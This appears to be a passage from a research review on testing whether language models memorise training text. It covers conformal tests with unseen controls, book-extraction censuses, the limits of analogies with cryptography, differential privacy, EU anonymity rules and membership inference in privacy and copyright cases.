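An author who wants to know whether a finished model has memorised a novel can't plant canaries or retrain the model, but can still borrow the idea behind indistinguishability and compare the evidence with what would happen if the secret were absent. Counterfactual memorisation makes that comparison by training models with and without the text. It takes much less computation to keep the same model and test how readily it produces similar passages that it cannot have trained on.

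Cooper and colleagues call those passages controls and the procedure a matched comparison. They used it to estimate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

### Matches without memorisation

Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat Wikipedia passages pasted into the prompt, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. The model repeated 70.1% of the first group exactly and 70.6% of the second. Someone who tested only the first group might have reported a 70.1% extraction rate.

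In 2024, Schwarzschild and others proposed a test in which a computer searches for a prompt, often gibberish, that makes the model output a chosen text. If the prompt is shorter than the text, the text counts as memorised. Using a slightly relaxed criterion for success, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a 17-token line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Llama 2 was trained. Passing this test is therefore not evidence that the model memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

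The problem has also reached copyright disputes. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu et al., 2026) reports that fine-tuned chatbots can reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. After prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper, Cooper (2026) criticised that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The figure includes every run of five or more words that the outputs share with the book, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. Because the prompts contain detailed summaries of the excerpts, a capable model could produce many of these short runs without having memorised anything.

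Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. But for 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports coverage of 20–51% with no matching run longer than 20 words. GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* when it was fine-tuned on synthetic stories instead of real books. That experiment changed the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't test whether the score depends on the model having trained on the tested book. Running the same procedure on books published after the model was trained would show how much of the 85–90% to discount.

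### The conformal test

Researchers have often run informal checks on unseen text. Cooper and colleagues turn the check into a rule for deciding when a score is high enough, which they call a conformal test:

1. The tester picks controls by the same rule as the texts under test, so that both have the same source, format and length, but the model cannot have trained on the controls.
2. The tester scores every text in the same way, for example by the probability that the model generates its suffix after its prefix.
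3. The tester sets a threshold from the ranking of the control scores, using a false-positive rate chosen before seeing any scores.
4. The tester concludes that the model has memorised a text only if the text scores above the threshold.

The ranking gives each text $s$ a p-value. With $N$ controls $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \left|\{i : \text{score}(w_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}\right|}{N + 1}$$

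Suppose there are 99 controls and the tester accepts a false-positive rate of 5%. The five highest control scores are $3 \times 10^{-4}$, $4 \times 10^{-6}$, $9 \times 10^{-8}$, $2 \times 10^{-8}$ and $5 \times 10^{-9}$. The threshold is the fifth-highest, since 5% of 100 is 5. Four texts might then come out like this:

| Score of the text | Controls that score at least as high | p-value | Conclusion |
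|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0 | 0.01 | Memorised |
| $10^{-7}$ | 2 | 0.03 | Memorised |
| $10^{-8}$ | 4 | 0.05 | Memorised |
| $4 \times 10^{-9}$ | 5 | 0.06 | None |

If the model had never trained on the text, the text would be another draw from the same source as the controls. Its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would rank in the top five only 5% of the time. This reasoning doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores, whereas LiRA fits normal distributions to its scores. However, the test needs many controls. With 99 of them, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

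The test also needs no special rule against prompts that ask the model to repeat a text. Such prompts raise the scores of the control texts as much as those of the training texts, so the threshold rises too and no text passes.

### Short and long passages

OLMo 2's training data is public, so Cooper and colleagues could check which texts the model had trained on. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. They gave the 32-billion-parameter model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10, or the next 50:

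| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the test would flag passages that the model never trained on. It is slightly higher than the rate among the controls, to allow for their limited number. For 10-token suffixes, the floor is 24% of the rate for training passages. Predictability could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent extractions, although the test can't be used to identify which ones. For 50-token suffixes, the floor comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

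Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, so it leaves no threshold to adjust. Cooper and colleagues therefore repeated the test with generation probabilities, assuming sampling from the top 40 tokens, and set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For 10-token suffixes, the threshold had to be 0.95, because the model was almost certain of some endings it had never trained on. For 50-token suffixes, it was only 0.0000089. They then calculated

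$$\text{calibrated rate} = \text{share of training passages above the threshold} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

This came to 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token ones. So the short suffixes gave ten times as many exact matches under greedy decoding, but less than half as much evidence of memorisation.

The 2.64% is also more than three times the greedy rate for the same passages. A passage just above the threshold would take, on average, more than 100,000 tries to appear, so an ordinary extraction test would miss it. Comparison with unseen text can therefore correct an extraction test by discounting matches that any good model would produce and by detecting leakage too faint to show up in the output.

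In Chen and Shokri's results, larger models needed fewer corrections, but this may have been because they were better at predicting text. The conformal test also helps with this problem, because it compares each model's scores with its own scores on unseen passages. With ordinary sampling and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the calibrated rate still rose with size, from 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to 9.08% for the 13-billion model and 11.38% for the 32-billion model. At a target of 0.1%, the two larger models both had rates of about 3.7%.

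### A census of four books

The conformal test estimates how much of a large collection a model has memorised, but an author wants to know about one book, whose overlapping passages are not independent draws. For this case, Cooper and colleagues use what they call a census. They score every 50-token suffix in the book and in a newer book by the same author, which came out after the model's training. They set the threshold at the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. This does not guarantee a false-positive rate, and the only support for the threshold is that nothing in the newer book scored above it.

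New books often quote old ones. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeats lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and a single famous quotation could push the threshold close to 1. Cooper and colleagues therefore had an AI model search for the sources of the highest-scoring passages, checked each one by hand, and removed those that came from earlier works.

They ran the census on Llama 3.1 70B with four pairs of books. Three showed extensive memorisation:

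| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share memorised | Share with a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one suffix passed its threshold of $10^{-24}$.

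Even a threshold as low as $10^{-21}$ for 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 38% per token. No passage that Dan Brown wrote in *The Secret of Secrets* scored higher than that. In their earlier study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1%, or about 87% per token. They chose that figure to be safe and said that it almost certainly undercounted memorisation.

The highest score from one book is an unreliable baseline, however, because a different control might set a different threshold, and a longer one has more chances to contain an unusually predictable passage. When the earlier study gave Llama prompts of 200 tokens or more from a novel published in 2025, one passage reached a probability above $10^{-16}$. The last column of the table shows that even with a threshold of $10^{-16}$, more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* counts as memorised.

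### Memorised but out of reach

A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to call such a passage extractable, and they propose a definition of extractable memorisation with two requirements:

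1. The passage's score clears the threshold set by the controls, which is evidence that the model has memorised it.
2. A fixed procedure produces the passage within a realistic number of tries, with a probability close to 1.

With 100,000 tries and a 95% chance of success, the second requirement cuts the 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code* to the 12.3% given in the first section. If outputs may differ from the original by up to five tokens, 18.7% of the book meets both requirements. The budget of 100,000 tries is only an example, and other budgets could be reasonable.

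The second requirement also applies to methods other than random sampling. Cooper and colleagues also used beam search, which took roughly as much compute as drawing 20 samples per passage. It recovered exact passages covering 10.4% of the book, including 1.8% that sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 tries.

A passage can also meet the second requirement and fail the first. A model may print a standard copyright notice every time, but if it prints notices it never trained on just as reliably, printing this one is no evidence that it was memorised. The definition used by Nasr and colleagues has no equivalent of the first requirement, so it would count the notice as extractable memorisation.

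### Completing text outside the training data

All of this assumes that when a model produces a long, distinctive text, that is good evidence it trained on the text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then looked for documents whose first 25 tokens made a model produce the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for about 150,000 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

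The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. A much stricter filter removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a deleted sequence, which cut nearly a third of the training data. Models trained on the remaining text still completed about 1% of the sequences.

Most of the survivors can be explained by near-duplicates in the data or by predictable patterns. One was a passage from a genealogy website asking where the Irish McSweeney family came from and what its coat of arms was. The site asks the same questions about other surnames, so the model needed only to fill in the name. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random selection of the survivors and found near-duplicates of every one. After the strictest filter, a larger share of the survivors were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All*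 (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and likewise found that many of the texts the model could complete were licences and other boilerplate.

Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates of training texts are not really unseen. They use a broad definition of membership, like the one discussed earlier, that measures distance in edits. Under that definition, many of the deleted sequences would still count as members, so in their view completing one is evidence of memorisation rather than a counterexample. The two papers partly agree (Percy Liang is an author of both). Liu and colleagues also conclude that exact overlap is a poor definition of membership, and they found no case of a model inventing a distinctive passage that happened to match.

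The reply works less well for Liu and colleagues' second experiment. They took recent texts, including a newspaper article and a social media post, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 scrambled copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in every copy with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters then completed the social media post word for word. No copy was within a few edits of the original, so the original would count as a non-member, although the model had plainly learned it from the training data. They had to construct the copies deliberately, and they did not achieve the same result with natural data. The experiment still shows that no edit distance will capture every way a model can learn a text.

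The conformal test protects against false positives like the Roman numerals only if the controls include similar patterns, and a random sample of Wikipedia passages will contain very few. A list of numerals would therefore score far above nearly all the controls, and the test would count it as memorised. The 5% or 0.1% false-positive rate holds for texts drawn at random from the same source as the controls, not for a text that somebody picked because the model completes it so well.

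For a copyright claim, it also matters which copy the model learned from. In the earlier study, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model could reproduce four short passages, including one from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. It had almost certainly memorised those words, but from another source.

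### Imperfect controls

Sometimes no good control exists. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a tester would have to use other unseen mysteries, or English prose in general. If that prose is harder to predict than Conan Doyle's, the threshold will be too low and the tester will count some merely predictable passages as memorised. Cooper and colleagues think such comparisons are still useful if the tester says clearly what the controls were.

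Even the Wikipedia controls may not match perfectly. The model knows less about the people and events in articles from 2024, so it could find the older passages easier to predict because it had learned the same facts elsewhere. The test would then count general knowledge as memorisation. Das and colleagues showed that a difference in dates can badly distort a membership test. The effect is probably smaller for 50-token suffixes than for 10-token ones, because knowing the facts rarely determines the exact wording of a long passage.

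Contaminated controls cause the opposite error. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before the cutoff, and ten of these were among the highest scorers. At the strictest setting, where a passage must outscore every control, removing the twelve raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. A tester who assumes that all recently dated text is new can therefore miss most of the memorisation the test could have found.

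Testing many texts of unknown origin can produce false claims even when the false-positive rate is low. At a rate of 0.1%, a tester who checks 5,000 texts that the model never trained on should expect about five false claims. Keeping the chance of even one false claim among them below 0.1% would take about five million controls.

The test limits false positives but not false negatives, since a passage that scores below the threshold might have scored higher with another prompt or decoding rule. Like cryptographers' definitions of security, it uses a comparison with a world in which the secret is absent, but it does not require considering every feasible attacker.

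A passage can score low even when it contains a secret that is easy to extract. Suppose a 50-token suffix from Alice's letter includes the three tokens of her ID, and the model gives each of those a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 47 a probability of 0.2. The whole suffix then has a probability of about $10^{-33}$, well below any of the thresholds for the four books. Yet someone who types the words leading up to the ID will get the full number 73% of the time. To detect this leak, the tester would have to score the ID by itself and compare it with other nine-digit numbers in the same place, as exposure does for canaries.

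## Where the comparison with a cipher breaks down

The argument from cryptography depends on a trained model resembling a ciphertext. The two are alike in that both are computed from text that somebody may want to keep private. But a ciphertext is meant for one reader, whereas a model is meant for many people, who use it because of what it reveals about the world. These differences limit how much of a cryptographic definition makes sense for a model.

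### No key

The receiver and the eavesdropper see the same ciphertext, and the only difference between them is that the receiver has the key. Lecture notes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *CSCI 5440* (2012) explain that if the receiver had no secret of some kind, the eavesdropper could carry out all the same steps and recover the same message.

A language model has no key to separate authorised users from attackers. A nurse who asks a hospital's chatbot about drug doses and a thief who wants Alice's ID use the same interface, and the model answers both. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that, to preserve privacy, a model must reveal private information only in the right contexts and to the right people. Training alone can't achieve this if the model has no information about who is asking.

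A cipher's key works because it is random and secret. The right prompt can likewise recover a memorised passage from a model, but a prompt such as "Alice's ID is" is neither random nor secret.

Developers can make some attacks harder by limiting what users can see and change. In a comparison of commercial services by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 returned the probabilities of the top 20 tokens and let users change the decoding settings, whereas GPT-5 did neither. But these limits also restrict honest users, and they don't protect a model whose weights are public.

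A language model has no key, so it cannot reveal information to its users while hiding it from everyone else, as a cipher does. Indistinguishability tests still work without a key, because they need only two cases and an attacker who tries to tell them apart.

### A language model turned into a cipher

Stevens and Su (2023), in *Memorization for Good*, added the key that an ordinary language model lacks. They built a cipher called SELM, which uses a language model's memorisation to send secret messages.

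In the simplest version of the idea, the sender fine-tunes a public model, GPT-2, until it outputs the message, then sends the receiver the changes to its weights. The receiver adds these to another copy of GPT-2 and runs it. The changes take up 496 megabytes, however short the message. Worse, an eavesdropper who intercepts them can do the same as the receiver. Anyone who downloads an ordinary fine-tuned model is in the same position as this eavesdropper.

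SELM solves both problems with a secret key:

1. The sender and receiver use the key to generate a random projection, a rule that converts a short list of numbers into changes to all 124 million of GPT-2's weights.
2. The sender picks random prompts and adjusts only the short list, until greedy decoding after each prompt produces the right part of the message.
3. The sender transmits the short list and the prompts.
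4. The receiver uses the projection to reconstruct the changes, adds them to GPT-2 and runs the prompts.

In symbols, the receiver's model has the weights

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P_k(v)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for GPT-2's public weights, $v$ for the short list and $P_k$ for the projection generated from the key $k$. An eavesdropper who runs the prompts without knowing $k$ gets gibberish. The sender also combines the key with a fresh random number for each message, so that the same message has a different ciphertext each time.

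Stevens and Su then played a practical version of the cipher game. They encrypted two 100-token messages 500 times each, with 10,000 numbers in the short list. They trained five standard classification programs on 800 of the ciphertexts and had them say which message had produced each of the other 200. One message was always a news article. The table shows the accuracy of the best program when it saw only six summary statistics of each ciphertext, such as the average of its numbers:

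| The other message | Original cipher | With overall size controlled | With full distribution controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another news article | 77% | 61% | 52% |
| Medical abstract | 87% | 55% | 50% |
| Random words | 86% | 85% | 49% |
| Random bytes | 100% | 99% | 58% |

The original cipher failed badly, even though nobody knew how to read its messages without the key. In *SELM*, Stevens and Su suggest that GPT-2's weights have to change more to memorise text that is unlike its training data. The numbers in the ciphertext are then larger, so an eavesdropper can learn what kind of message it contains without reading it.

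To fix this, Stevens and Su added a penalty during encryption. One version pushes the overall size of the numbers towards a fixed target, and the other pushes their whole distribution towards a bell curve. With the second version, only one of 40 tests, some of which used the full ciphertext, beat guessing at the 5% significance level. That test was right 58% of the time, an advantage of 0.16. If all the programs had been guessing, about two of the 40 tests would be expected to reach that level by chance, so this is weak evidence of a leak. The 39 failures are also weak evidence of security, because they cover only a few standard attacks. Stevens and Su say that SELM is not yet semantically secure.

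A larger penalty would have prevented GPT-2 from memorising the messages perfectly. SELM is also about 24 million times slower than AES in the settings tested. But it shows that cryptographers' concern about partial leaks applies to memorised text too, at least when a key hides the text itself. We can learn much less from it about ordinary models, because an attacker can simply run them.

### A useful model has to reveal something

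A language model must reveal something about its training data to be useful, unlike a ciphertext, which should be useless to anyone without the key. Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed, because they wanted to publish facts about a population without exposing the people in it. In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about an individual that people could not learn without that access. This is close to semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali defined five years later.

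In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this goal. Suppose a database gives the average heights of women of various nationalities, and an attacker knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the database gives that average as 66 inches, the attacker can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall. The attacker's hint reveals little on its own, but combined with the database it exposes her height, even if the database contains no record of her.

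The general proof uses the database's useful answers as a key. Suppose Alice's secret is the digit 7, and the database will publish a statistic whose last digit, 5, outsiders cannot predict. Someone who has seen the data adds the two digits, drops the tens and announces the result, 2. Nobody can learn the secret from the announcement alone, because any secret digit could have produced it. But anyone who looks up the statistic can undo the addition and find the 7.

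Dwork and Naor (2010) explain in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that the attack also works with approximate answers, because the hint can include enough information to correct the errors. Limiting the attacker's computing power does not prevent it either, since the calculation is easy. They accept that the attacker is arguably contrived, because someone who knows the data has to construct the hint. The result shows that a guarantee against all disclosure is impossible, but it does not show that such disclosures are common.

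The problem doesn't arise with ciphers because someone who knows a message can't predict its ciphertext, and so can't construct a hint that becomes useful once an attacker sees the ciphertext. With a database, someone who knows the data also knows roughly what its users will learn.

Dwork's solution was differential privacy, which limits only the difference that a person's own record makes. Someone may still learn Gross's height, but she could not have prevented this by withholding her record. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives the example of a study that links smoking to lung cancer. Anyone who knows that you smoke can infer from the study that you have a higher risk, whether or not you took part.

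Likewise, no useful language model can keep every fact about its training data secret, so semantic security is the wrong standard for the training data as a whole. Indistinguishability tests still make sense if the two cases differ in only one record. The definition of memorisation used here makes a similar allowance by subtracting what a model would predict using general knowledge of language.

Dwork and Naor think the guarantee should weaken as more records share a secret, because the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups. This reasoning makes sense for the link between smoking and cancer, but less sense for a poem that appears on a thousand websites, because the poet may not want a model to recite it.

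### Choosing the two cases

In the cipher game, the attacker can pick the two messages that are easiest to tell apart. Salem and colleagues describe three ways of choosing the texts in a game about a model. Drawing them at random measures the average risk, fixing them in advance measures the risk to particular texts, and letting the attacker choose them measures the worst case. The attacker has the most control in the game that corresponds to differential privacy, choosing both the two records and the rest of the training data.

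A security proof for a cipher can cover every possible pair of messages, but an experiment on a language model covers only the pairs of training texts that somebody tests. Testing another pair may require training the model again, whereas encrypting another pair of messages takes a fraction of a second. Canaries reduce the computation needed, but testers still have to guess which kinds of text will leak most.

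When the secret is existing text, no model can satisfy a definition that requires every attacker to fail, because one possible attacker is a program that has the text written into it and does not use the model. The cipher game avoids this problem by flipping a coin, and canaries avoid it by using a randomly chosen secret, but a letter that somebody has already written involves no such random choice.

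It is also hard to say where a secret in ordinary text begins and ends. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) treats a secret as an unbroken run of sensitive tokens. A model keeps it confidential if nobody can tell whether the model was trained on those tokens or on a version of the text with them masked. This definition closely follows the cipher game and works well for Alice's ID. But the paper notes that secrets can be correlated, so that one reveals another.

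Credit card numbers have a fixed format, but *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* points out that other secrets are embedded in prose, concern several people, or are known to a group of friends. Suppose a friend of Alice's writes, "I drove her to chemotherapy again on Tuesday." The sentence reveals that Alice has cancer without using her name or the word "cancer". Masking "chemotherapy" may not hide this if the next sentence mentions her wig. A tester must decide what the secret is before writing a second version without it.

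In *Data Reconstruction*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) offer a way to avoid some of these problems. They doubt that a single definition can cover every reconstruction attack, so they don't fix a prior for the secret. Their definition, Narcissus resiliency, instead compares the attacker's output with both the real training data and a fresh dataset from the same source. The system is secure if no attacker's output fits the real data much more often than the fresh data.

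Suppose an attacker queries a model and produces Alice's ID number, "123 456 789", and a standard software licence. Only the ID counts as a successful attack, because the licence would probably appear in a fresh collection of documents as well, while the ID almost certainly would not. Swanberg and colleagues note that the same framework covers membership inference, differential privacy and several guarantees for encryption.

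This generality comes with a looser limit for models with differential privacy. Under Cohen and colleagues' formula, an attacker with a prior of $p$ succeeds with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$ and a prior of 40%, the limit is 109%, which rules out nothing. Swanberg and colleagues' formula gives a limit of 64%.

A more basic problem is that nobody can draw a fresh copy of the internet, and newer documents are an imperfect substitute. Researchers can still run indistinguishability tests on natural text, but they can't assume that any one result applies to every secret in the training data.

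### Why the advantage cannot be negligible

A longer key gives an attacker far more possibilities to try. In the Hong Kong lecture notes, a cipher that shifts every letter by the same secret amount has 26 keys. With four separate shifts there are about 457,000, and a random 128-bit key has more than $10^{38}$ possible values. The extra length adds very little work for the receiver, so cryptographers can require the attacker's advantage to be too small for anyone to notice.

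Training cannot meet the same demand. Suppose that a model trains on a billion documents, and that changing any one of them gives an attacker an advantage of at most $1/2^{55}$, the figure that Bellare and Rogaway calculated for AES. Now replace the documents with blank pages, one at a time. Each replacement adds at most $1/2^{55}$ to the advantage of someone trying to tell the new model from the original. After a billion replacements, the total is at most

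$$\frac{10^9}{2^{55}} \approx \frac{1}{36{,}000{,}000}$$

So hardly anyone could tell the real model from one trained on blank pages, which means that it learned almost nothing.

Vadhan shows that a limit on the advantage alone cannot work. With $n$ records, a limit of $1/(2n)$ or less makes the result useless, because at least half the time it does not depend on the data. But a limit of $1/(2n)$ or more allows a procedure that publishes a randomly chosen record in full half the time and nothing otherwise, because each person's record changes the probabilities by only $1/(2n)$.

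Differential privacy deals with this by limiting the ratio of the two probabilities. The procedure could never publish Alice's letter if the letter was not in the data, so even a small chance of publishing it when it is in the data makes the ratio infinite. The guarantee can therefore allow a moderate $\varepsilon$, such as 0.1, so that the model can learn something. Vadhan still wants $\delta$ to be as small as cryptographers would demand, because $\delta$ can be the probability of a disaster such as publishing the entire dataset.

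Reducing $\varepsilon$ further usually makes the model worse, whereas a longer key does not make a decrypted message any less accurate.

This also weakens the proofs that security in one game implies security in another. In the version used by Salem and colleagues, an attacker with an advantage of $a$ in one game can be turned into one with an advantage of at least $c \times a$ in another, for some constant $c$. If $c$ is 0.01, an advantage of 0.5 in the first game guarantees an advantage of only 0.005 in the second. That would still be a serious break of a cipher, but for an ordinary model it is tiny and gives little evidence about whether the original attack exists.

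A pass-or-fail test in the style of cryptography is therefore unsuitable for most models. But cryptographers also have a tradition, called concrete security, of stating exactly how much an attacker can achieve with a given amount of computation. Salem and colleagues follow this tradition when they keep track of $c$, and so do Liu and colleagues when they express what extraction requires in bits. Tests of memorisation can be just as exact if they measure how much a model leaks instead of requiring that it leak nothing.

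### Protected text that is not secret

A cipher has nothing left to protect once its message is public, but someone may still object when a model recites a bestseller that anyone can buy. Liu and colleagues stress that just because people can find or guess a famous passage doesn't mean a model may freely output it.

Kaplan and colleagues illustrate the opposite view with the *Mona Lisa*. In their example, every large enough collection of images contains the painting. An attacker who "reconstructs" it from a model trained on one of them has achieved very little, because anybody could have produced it without the model. Under Narcissus resiliency, the attack would not count, because the painting would fit a fresh collection just as well. This makes sense for privacy, but it is a poor way to measure how readily the model makes copies.

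This is the strongest obstacle to replacing extraction tests altogether. A defender of indistinguishability can reply that such copying concerns copyright rather than leakage. That is reasonable, but anyone who makes this reply concedes that researchers need extraction tests for some purposes.

### Closer comparisons

Cryptographers also study problems in which the output is meant for other people to use, as a trained model is. Secure computation lets several people compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. Program obfuscation tries to scramble a program so that people can run it without learning how it works.

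| Setting | What other people receive | What they may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | A ciphertext | Nothing except the message's length |
| Secure computation | The result of a joint calculation | Whatever follows from the result and their own inputs |
| Program obfuscation | A scrambled program that still works | Whatever they could learn by running it |
| Differential privacy | Statistics or a trained model | Nearly the same as without any one record |

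Secure computation suits elections and auctions, where everyone should learn the result but not the individual votes or bids. But the result can reveal the inputs. If two colleagues securely compute their average salary and get $60,000, the one who earns $50,000 knows that the other earns $70,000. The computation still meets the definition of security, because the colleague worked this out from the average and their own salary. Dwork remarks that secure computation does not protect privacy if the function itself reveals private information.

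Two hospitals could use secure computation to train a model together without either seeing the other's records during training. The finished model might still output those records to anyone who queried it, because secure computation does not limit what the model memorises.

Obfuscation is a closer comparison in one way, because it compares what people can learn from a program's internal workings with what they can learn from its outputs. Access to the weights of a perfectly obfuscated model would reveal no more than access to it as a chatbot. But the model would still output Alice's ID one time in three if the original did. Barak and others have proved that some functions cannot be obfuscated. Dwork and Naor find the similarity between obfuscation and private databases intriguing but superficial.

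Both definitions take the function as given and protect everything else. Testing for memorisation means asking whether the function itself is safe to release, so a statistical database is a better comparison than any of the cryptographic ones. Vadhan points out that most of cryptography would become trivial if everyone had a trusted third party to carry their messages or count their votes. Such a party would not solve the problem for a database or a model. A hospital may guard its patients' records perfectly, but if it releases a model trained on them, it still has to decide how much the model may reveal.

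## Which measure suits privacy and which suits copyright

A hospital deciding how much its model may reveal can get some guidance from the law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If a model trained on patients' records is anonymous, the regulation does not apply to the model itself. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains when a model counts as anonymous.

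### When a model is anonymous

The EDPB does not treat a model as anonymous just because it consists of weights rather than records, since weights can still retain information from the original data. It considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

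The standard covers every person, so averages such as median exposure or AUC are poor evidence that a model meets it. The highest exposures and the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate are better evidence.

The standard also covers leaks that an exact-match test would miss. *SoK: Semantic Privacy in Large Language Models* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical password that contains the date 2000-04-01. The model never prints the date, but its output reveals that the password's owner likes to combine her birth year with a spring date. Anyone who knows her birth year then has about 92 dates to try.

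The EDPB says regulators should consider the means that people are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and who has access to the model. It does not expect a model to resist every conceivable attacker. A model that only hospital staff can query may need less testing than one that anybody can download. The EDPB also accepts, as cryptographers do, that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the developer tried.

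The opinion's list of attacks to test includes both kinds of measure: regurgitation of training data and reconstruction, but also membership inference and attribute inference (working out a detail about a person, such as their age or diagnosis). It does not specify how small a chance must be to count as insignificant, or how well a membership attack must work before a model stops being anonymous. A developer who measures a true-positive rate of 2% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% can't tell from the opinion whether the model passes.

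### What membership gives away

A membership test reveals none of the text in a record, but it can reveal a diagnosis, as in the earlier example of the patients with an infectious disease. The record does not have to mention the disease. Suppose a clinic for people with HIV trains a model on letters to its patients, including one that only confirms the time of an appointment. If an insurer has a copy of that letter and can establish that the model was trained on it, the insurer learns the patient's diagnosis.

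The test can do harm even if it misses most patients. Suppose the insurer has a million applicants, of whom 1,000 are patients at the clinic, and holds a similar letter about each applicant. Its test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 0.01% of non-members, so it flags 100 patients and about 100 other people. Someone it flags has about a 50% chance of having HIV, compared with 0.1% before the test. The insurer may refuse to insure the people it flags, including those flagged by mistake.

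This attack is limited because the insurer needs the letter, or something close to it, before it can run the test. If the only suitable document stated the diagnosis, the insurer would already know it. Membership also reveals much less when the model was trained on a large crawl of the web, because it shows only that a page was online. Membership tests therefore matter most for models trained on a narrow collection of sensitive records.

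### Who is asking

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. On this theory, sharing information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which people first shared it. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms people share it. For example, Alice's oncologist may tell her family doctor, but not her employer, that she has cancer.

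Brown and colleagues raise the objection against differential privacy and attempts to remove sensitive details from training data, but it also applies to tests of memorisation. If a hospital's chatbot states Alice's diagnosis, an extraction test counts a success whether her oncologist or her employer typed the prompt. A membership test doesn't distinguish between these cases either.

Differential privacy also protects a secret less as more records contain it, even if the secret is still private. If Alice's friends discuss her illness in thirty messages in a private group chat, the guarantee weakens with each message, even though all thirty went to people she trusts. An extraction test, on the other hand, would count a town hall's phone number as a leak if the model had memorised it, although the town hall wants people to have the number.

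Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. This would protect the group chat, but a hospital that wants a model of its own records can't follow the advice. Contextual integrity is more useful for designing the test, since it does not supply a number to replace an extraction rate or an advantage. The hospital could decide which staff are entitled to which details, then measure how often the chatbot gives those details to someone else.

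### What the copyright cases ask

Copyright protects expression, such as the particular words of a novel, but not facts or ideas. Lawsuits over generative AI concern several different acts, each of which calls for different evidence:

| What the copyright owner claims | What a measurement can help to show |
|---|---|
| The developer copied the work in order to train the model | The work was in the training data |
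| The model itself contains a copy | The weights encode the work, and someone can get it out |
| The model's outputs are copies | Users receive text or images close to the original |

Most of the lawsuits that Lemley and Cooper count make the first claim. A membership test could support it, but the developer's files are much better evidence. A membership test is not enough to support the other two claims, because a model can be trained on a novel without memorising any of it.

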